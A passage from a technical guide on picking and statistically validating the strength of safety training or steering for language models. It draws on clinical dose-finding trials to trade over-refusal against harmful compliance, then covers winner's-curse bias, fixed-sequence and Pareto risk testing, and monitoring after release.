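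Some clinical trial designs only allow the dose to increase. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, simulates trials of this kind and notes that they cannot return to an earlier dose. Developers don't need this restriction because training runs, although they still cost money, can be repeated and undone.

### When a plain grid is better

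Testing every dose on a plain grid is the better choice for steering, weight extrapolation and the number of epochs. Steering and weight extrapolation need no new training, and one long run can supply every dose in an epoch sweep. An adaptive rule would therefore save little or nothing, and the grid would also show whether the curve changes direction.

The choice between a sequential search and a full grid is less clear-cut for β or the share of safety data, because each dose needs its own training run. If over-refusal rises steadily with dose and each run measures it accurately, the developer can find the highest acceptable dose out of 15 in four runs by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. The grid takes 15 runs, but with enough computers they can all happen at once and finish in a quarter of the time.

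Halving becomes unreliable near the limit, where variation between runs at the same dose can send the search the wrong way. The CRM handles this better because it uses all the results together, provided the calculation includes that variation. It could be useful for a large model when the developer can do perhaps five or six runs and has good reason to expect a rising curve. But it concentrates those runs around one dose, and O'Quigley and Conaway acknowledge that this makes the rest of the curve hard to estimate. They don't consider this a serious drawback in a phase I trial, but it is for a developer who also wants to know how helpfulness and harmful compliance change with dose.

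The 3+3 rule is not useful for alignment training, because it is designed to make decisions from three or six patients, and a developer can test hundreds of prompts at almost no cost.

EWOC's limit on the probability of an overdose is useful even without the rest of the design. A developer can apply it to a grid by rejecting any dose with more than, say, a 25% chance of exceeding the tolerance limit. The full design makes most sense when a developer tests new versions on real users. A bad dose can harm those users, much as it can harm patients, so there is good reason to start low.

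The FDA's advice to compare several doses side by side applies best to alignment training, because such a comparison doesn't require the response to rise with dose and measures benefit as well as harm. Several training runs at each dose take the place of randomly assigned patients.

### Have developers used these designs?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the 3+3 rule, the CRM or EWOC to alignment training. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well language models choose designs for 617 dose-finding trials in cancer.

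The closest methods to these designs are for steering. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) scans a range of strengths and keeps the strongest one at which at least 75% of the model's turns are coherent and the text still shifts in the intended direction. This is in effect an informal MTD with a target rate of 25% incoherent turns. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the best strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. That is closer to the FDA's current approach, because the largest tolerable strength is only the upper limit of the search.

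*TRACE* (2026) comes closest to a safety trial. It tests four steering strengths on 200 harmful and 200 safe responses, with 0.5 as the default. It uses a higher strength only if the attack success rate falls and four quality limits hold. One limit is that steering may spoil at most 20 of the 200 safe responses.

This limit applies to the observed count, just as the CRM's rule applies to the best estimate. A strength that spoils exactly 20 responses therefore passes, even though there is about a 55% chance that its true rate is above 10%. EWOC usually limits that chance to 25%, which would lower the cutoff to 16 responses.

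## Choosing and testing an operating point

The operating point is the dose used to train the model that the developer releases. To choose it, the developer needs a way to weigh gains in one response against losses in another. The developer then needs to test the chosen dose on data that wasn't used to choose it.

### Three decision rules

The table contains invented results for five doses of safety training. Harmful compliance is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Utility is the win rate minus the over-refusal rate minus five times the harmful compliance rate.

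| Dose (invented data) | Win rate | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2% | 12% | −10 |
| 2 | 61% | 3% | 6% | 28 |
| 3 | 58% | 4% | 3% | 39 |
| 4 | 55% | 7% | 1% | 43 |
| 5 | 50% | 15% | 1% | 30 |

Maximizing the utility selects dose 4. A developer could instead set tolerance limits, say 5% for over-refusal and 10% for harmful compliance, and take the most helpful dose that meets both. Doses 2 and 3 qualify, and this rule selects dose 2 because it has the higher win rate. The Pareto rule removes a dose if another dose is at least as good on every response and better on at least one. It removes only dose 5, which dose 4 beats.

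The Pareto rule needs no weights or limits, but it often rules out few options. *TRACE* compared several ways of making Qwen3-8B safer on prompts from the WildGuard dataset. It measured attack success on prompts that had originally led to harmful responses, and refusals on those that had led to safe ones.

| Method | Attack success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |
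| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| Steering only when a prompt meets a learned condition | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Steering every response towards refusal | 0% | 96.5% |

No method in this table beats another on both measures, so the Pareto rule would keep all five, including the one that refuses almost everything. The rule also wouldn't help choose a strength for the refusal vectors in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, because they raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

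Tolerance limits have the opposite problem, because they put no penalty on 4.9% and reject 5.1%. Dose 3 has half the harmful compliance of dose 2 and a win rate three points lower, but the limits don't count that reduction in its favour. With a utility alone, a large gain on one response can offset an unacceptable result on another. The developer can combine the two by ruling out doses that break a limit and then maximizing utility among the rest, which selects dose 3 here.

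### Where the weights come from

The weight of five means the developer would give up five points of win rate to prevent one point of harmful compliance. If the weight on over-refusal stays at one, dose 2 has the highest utility for any weight on harmful compliance below 1.33, dose 3 for weights from 1.33 to 3, and dose 4 for weights above 3. Two colleagues who prefer weights of 4 and 10 would therefore choose the same dose, so they don't have to settle their disagreement.

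The CRM and EWOC control only toxicity, but some clinical designs weigh it against efficacy. In EffTox, for example, statisticians ask doctors which combinations of the two they consider equally good. The doctors might say that a drug that helps half of the patients with no severe side effects is as good as one that helps everybody but causes severe side effects in 60%. A curve through several such combinations shows how much added efficacy would justify a given increase in toxicity. If the curve is a straight line, each extra percentage point of toxicity must be offset by 0.83 points of efficacy. The design gives the next patients the dose with the best trade-off, as long as it meets a minimum for efficacy and a maximum for toxicity.

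The doctors' answer is a value judgement, so no trial result can prove it right or wrong, and patients with no alternative treatment may judge differently. For a language model, the two harms also fall on different people, because over-refusal affects users with harmless questions, while harmful compliance may hurt someone who never used the model.

The judgement is easier to make with counts than with percentages. Suppose a million requests include 10,000 harmless but alarming ones and 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Moving from dose 2 to dose 4 would cause 400 more false refusals and prevent 50 harmful responses, or eight false refusals for each harmful response prevented. If jailbreak attempts were ten times rarer, the ratio would be 80 to one, and the same developer might reasonably choose a smaller dose.

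### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose five doses all produce a true over-refusal rate of 6%, above the 5% limit. In a test with 250 prompts, the model trained at each dose has about a 26% chance of refusing 12 or fewer and appearing to meet the limit. If the developer tests each dose on different prompts, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the five will appear to meet it.

The same thing happens with helpfulness. A win rate measured on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of five equally good doses will score about 2.6 points above its true win rate on average. Testing all the doses on the same prompts reduces this bias, because some of the error is then common to all of them, but does not remove it. *SafeStart* (2026) reran the same models on the same 472 harmful requests in a different order, always taking the most likely token.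 The attack success rate still changed by as much as 2.75 points, because batched computations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible.

This is the winner's curse mentioned earlier. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it in public rankings of language models, where scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well. After 19 rounds, their measured improvement was too high by 10.8 points when they chose among changes using 16 test items, 6.1 points with 64 items and 1.8 points with 256. A sweep of five doses involves far fewer choices, so its bias should usually be smaller.

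The remedy is to choose the dose on one set of data and report its results on another. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, did this for a method that makes text generators use more rare words, where the dose is the number of rare words it inserts. Their standard dose gave a model called LangFlow 1.25 times as many rare words as human text. They chose a smaller dose with one random seed and evaluated it with two others, and the result was 1.03 times the human rate. The seeds changed only the generated text, since the model itself was frozen. For a training dose, a new seed would also have to mean a new training run. (Zheng and colleagues had a similar separation when they picked ExPO's α with a reward model and reported scores on other benchmarks.)

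A developer with too few prompts to set some aside can split them repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, score the candidates on one part of each split, measure performance on the other part, and average over the splits. Their default setting weights each candidate by the exponential of its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the five win rates in the invented table, each dose would get a weight between 19% and 21%, so the result would be close to the average performance of a dose picked at random. Estimating the performance of the best dose requires a setting that favours high scores much more strongly.

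### Testing doses in a fixed order

Separate test data remove the bias, but the developer still has to decide how far below the limit a measured rate must be. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats this as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Choose a tolerance limit θ and an error level ε, both 5% in this example.
2. For each dose, state the null hypothesis that its true over-refusal rate is above θ.
3. Fix the order of the doses, using prior knowledge or separate data.
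4. Test the first dose on new prompts. Its p-value is the probability of so few refusals if the true rate were exactly θ.
5. If the p-value is at most ε, approve the dose and test the next one. Otherwise stop.

Since over-refusal usually rises with the dose, the developer might test the smallest dose first. Suppose the model trained at dose 1 refuses 22 of 1,000 new harmless prompts (p < 0.0001) and the model trained at dose 2 refuses 35 (p = 0.014). Both doses pass. At dose 3 the model refuses 40 (p = 0.08), which fails, so the developer approves doses 1 and 2 and does not test doses 4 and 5.

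Dose 3 fails even though its measured refusal rate of 4% is below the limit, because a model with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 4% or lower 8% of the time. To pass, a dose can produce at most 38 refusals in 1,000 prompts. A dose with a true rate of 4% therefore has only about a 41% chance of passing, and raising this to 90% would take about 3,700 prompts.

Testing several doses usually requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides ε by the number of doses, so with five doses the p-value could be at most 0.01, and dose 2 would fail. Fixed-sequence testing can use the full 5% for every test because it stops at the first failure. The developer can approve a bad dose only if the earliest bad dose in the order passes, and that dose is tested once, with at most a 5% chance of passing. This holds for any order, even if the tests are not independent, so all the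 doses can share the same prompts.

A poor order reduces power, however, because one bad dose near the start prevents the procedure from reaching the good ones after it. This could happen if over-refusal falls before it rises. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points that share the error level, such as one at each end of the range with 2.5% each.

The choice of p-value matters just as much. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, derive a simple one, $\exp(-2n(\theta-\hat r)^2)$, for a measured rate $\hat r$ below θ on $n$ prompts. It works for any score between 0 and 1, but for 35 refusals out of 1,000 it gives 0.64, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.014. With the simple one, a dose would need 11 refusals or fewer to pass. For yes-or-no outcomes, Farzaneh and Simeone recommend the exact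 calculation, which is also used for the figures above.

The guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\hat x)\le\theta\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\hat x$ is the chosen dose and $R(\hat x)$ is its true over-refusal rate on the kind of prompts that the test sampled. The probability is over the random draw of test prompts. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with new prompts, at most 5% of the repetitions would approve a dose that breaks the limit. This is different from a 95% probability that one particular approved dose is acceptable. As Farzaneh and Simeone stress, the guarantee also doesn't mean that the dose is the best one, that failures never occur, or that performance is the same under all conditions.

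The guarantee covers all the approved doses at once, so the developer can pick any of them for any reason. If the developer picks one for its high win rate on the same test, the over-refusal limit still holds, but the reported win rate is again too high.

### Several limits at once

Dose 1 passed the over-refusal test, but its harmful compliance of 12% breaks the other limit. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) extends the procedure to several limits. The developer splits the data in two. On the first part, the developer measures every response and discards the doses that another dose beats. For each remaining dose, the developer calculates one p-value per limit and keeps the largest, then orders the doses by that value, from smallest to largest. The developer then runs fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second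 part, using each dose's largest p-value calculated from that part. The test uses the largest p-value because the null hypothesis is now that the dose breaks at least one limit, so approval requires evidence that the dose meets every limit.

Suppose the invented table came from 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 jailbreak attempts. The largest p-values are then 0.001 for dose 2, 0.08 for dose 3, 0.98 for dose 1 and over 0.99 for dose 4, so the developer tests the doses in that order. On the second part, dose 2 refuses 35 harmless prompts and complies with 65 jailbreak attempts. Its largest p-value is 0.014, for over-refusal, so it passes. Dose 3 fails because its largest p-value is again 0.08, which leaves dose 2 as the only approved dose. A developer who preferred dose 3 for its utility would have needed a larger test.

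Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on text classifiers with 6,480 combinations of settings that made the models faster but less accurate. When they picked the fastest combination that met the accuracy limit on the available data, its true accuracy broke the limit in more than the permitted 10% of trials. Pareto Testing stayed within 10% and found faster combinations than other methods with the same guarantee. Its advantage comes from not testing thousands of poor combinations, so it would be small for a sweep of five doses and larger for one that varies β, the number of epochs and the share of safety data together.

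A setting chosen without testing every limit can break the untested ones. In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, a wireless network has limits on the delays of two classes of users. Testing only the first limit led to settings that broke the second in 83% of runs, and testing only the second led to settings that broke the first in 87%. The same could easily happen with limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal.

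When no dose passes, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues select none, which leaves the developer to improve the training data or run a larger test. *TRACE* used a steering strength for all six of its combinations of model and dataset, but in three of them that strength failed to meet one of its four quality limits.

Farzaneh and Simeone consider only settings that developers can change after training, such as decoding temperature, because every new training setting requires another run. In *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) also consider training settings, such as the weight of a fairness term in the loss. They reduce the number of runs by searching only among settings that are likely to pass and still perform well.

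### Harm too rare to observe

For serious harm, the limit may be so low that a good test result contains no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $r$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound on the rate:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. If the plan allows for one failure, the numbers rise to about 4,700 and 474,000. The developer has to set the plan in advance, because even a bad model will eventually produce 3,000 clean trials in a row if testing continues until it does.

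A model that only just meets the limit will probably fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

The trials must also be independent. Sampling 300 responses to each of 1,000 prompts gives 300,000 responses but tests only 1,000 prompts. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 always triggers the harm. There is a 61% chance that the sample includes none of these prompts, and then all 300,000 responses will be clean. The formula would put the rate below 1 in 100,000 when it is really 50 times higher.

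An automatic judge adds its own errors. If it misses 20% of harmful responses, the developer needs 375,000 clean trials instead of 300,000. If it also wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, people will have to check about 375 false alarms.

### When the guarantee stops applying

Users may start to send different prompts after release. Suppose a model refuses 3.5% of harmless prompts in the test, but a tenth of the harmless prompts it later receives are medical questions, and it refuses 30% of those. If it still refuses 3.5% of the rest, its over-refusal rate rises to about 6.2%, above the limit, even though the model has not changed. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts as an open problem for the whole method. Developers can reduce the risk by sampling test prompts from recent use, setting separate limits for important subjects and retesting when the mix of prompts changes.

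Attackers are harder to cover because they look for prompts that work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and others can copy a successful prompt once it becomes public. A better test gives skilled testers who know the safeguards a fixed number of attempts at a harmful goal, and counts the whole attack as a success if any attempt works. The bound then applies to attackers with similar skill and persistence, but it can't cover methods invented after the test.

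Judge errors can make a test too strict or too lenient. If a judge catches 60% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, a true harmful compliance rate of 10% will be measured as 6%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a small set of responses that people have also labelled. If the judge catches a share $t$ of real refusals and wrongly labels a share $f$ of answers as refusals, a limit of $\theta$ on the true refusal rate becomes a limit of $f+(t-f)\theta$ on the rate measured by the judge. With $t=90\%$ and $f=3\%$, a 5% limit on over-refusal becomes 7.35%.

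The cutoff must be lower still, because $t$ and $f$ are only estimates. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, of which 20 are refusals, the formula from Feng and colleagues gives a cutoff of 5.95%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.4%. A test on the 500 human labels alone would also have a cutoff of about 3.4%, so this judge adds nothing. If $f$ were 1%, the cutoff would correspond to a true rate of 3.9%, and the judge would be of some use. Feng and colleagues also find that a judge improves on direct human labelling only if it is accurate enough.

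The guarantee covers only the model that the developer tested, and retraining at the same setting produces a different one. This is also true when the guarantee is extended to training settings, because the probability is still over the draw of test data, not over training runs. The simplest solution is to release the exact weights that were tested and test any later version again. Approving the setting itself takes many more training runs. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs at a setting meet the limit, a developer would need 29 runs that all meet it, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

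Each retest needs new prompts. If the developer adjusts the next version after seeing which prompts the last one failed, those prompts have become selection data, and the bias returns.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what the test missed, but repeating an ordinary test every week would eventually raise a false alarm. Farzaneh and Simeone describe the e-process, a method that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. To monitor a 5% limit on over-refusal, the developer could start with a score of 1 and have people check a random sample of harmless requests. Each refusal multiplies the score by 1.6, and each answer multiplies it by 0.968. While the true rate is 5% or less, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate were 8% from the start, the score would typically reach 20 after about 370 requests. The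 developer could then return to the previous model or a smaller dose.

The same method would be far too slow for harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses. To find such harm, developers depend on user reports and on automatic filters that pick out suspicious conversations for people to read. These can reveal individual failures but can't give a reliable estimate of their rate, because nobody knows how many go undetected.
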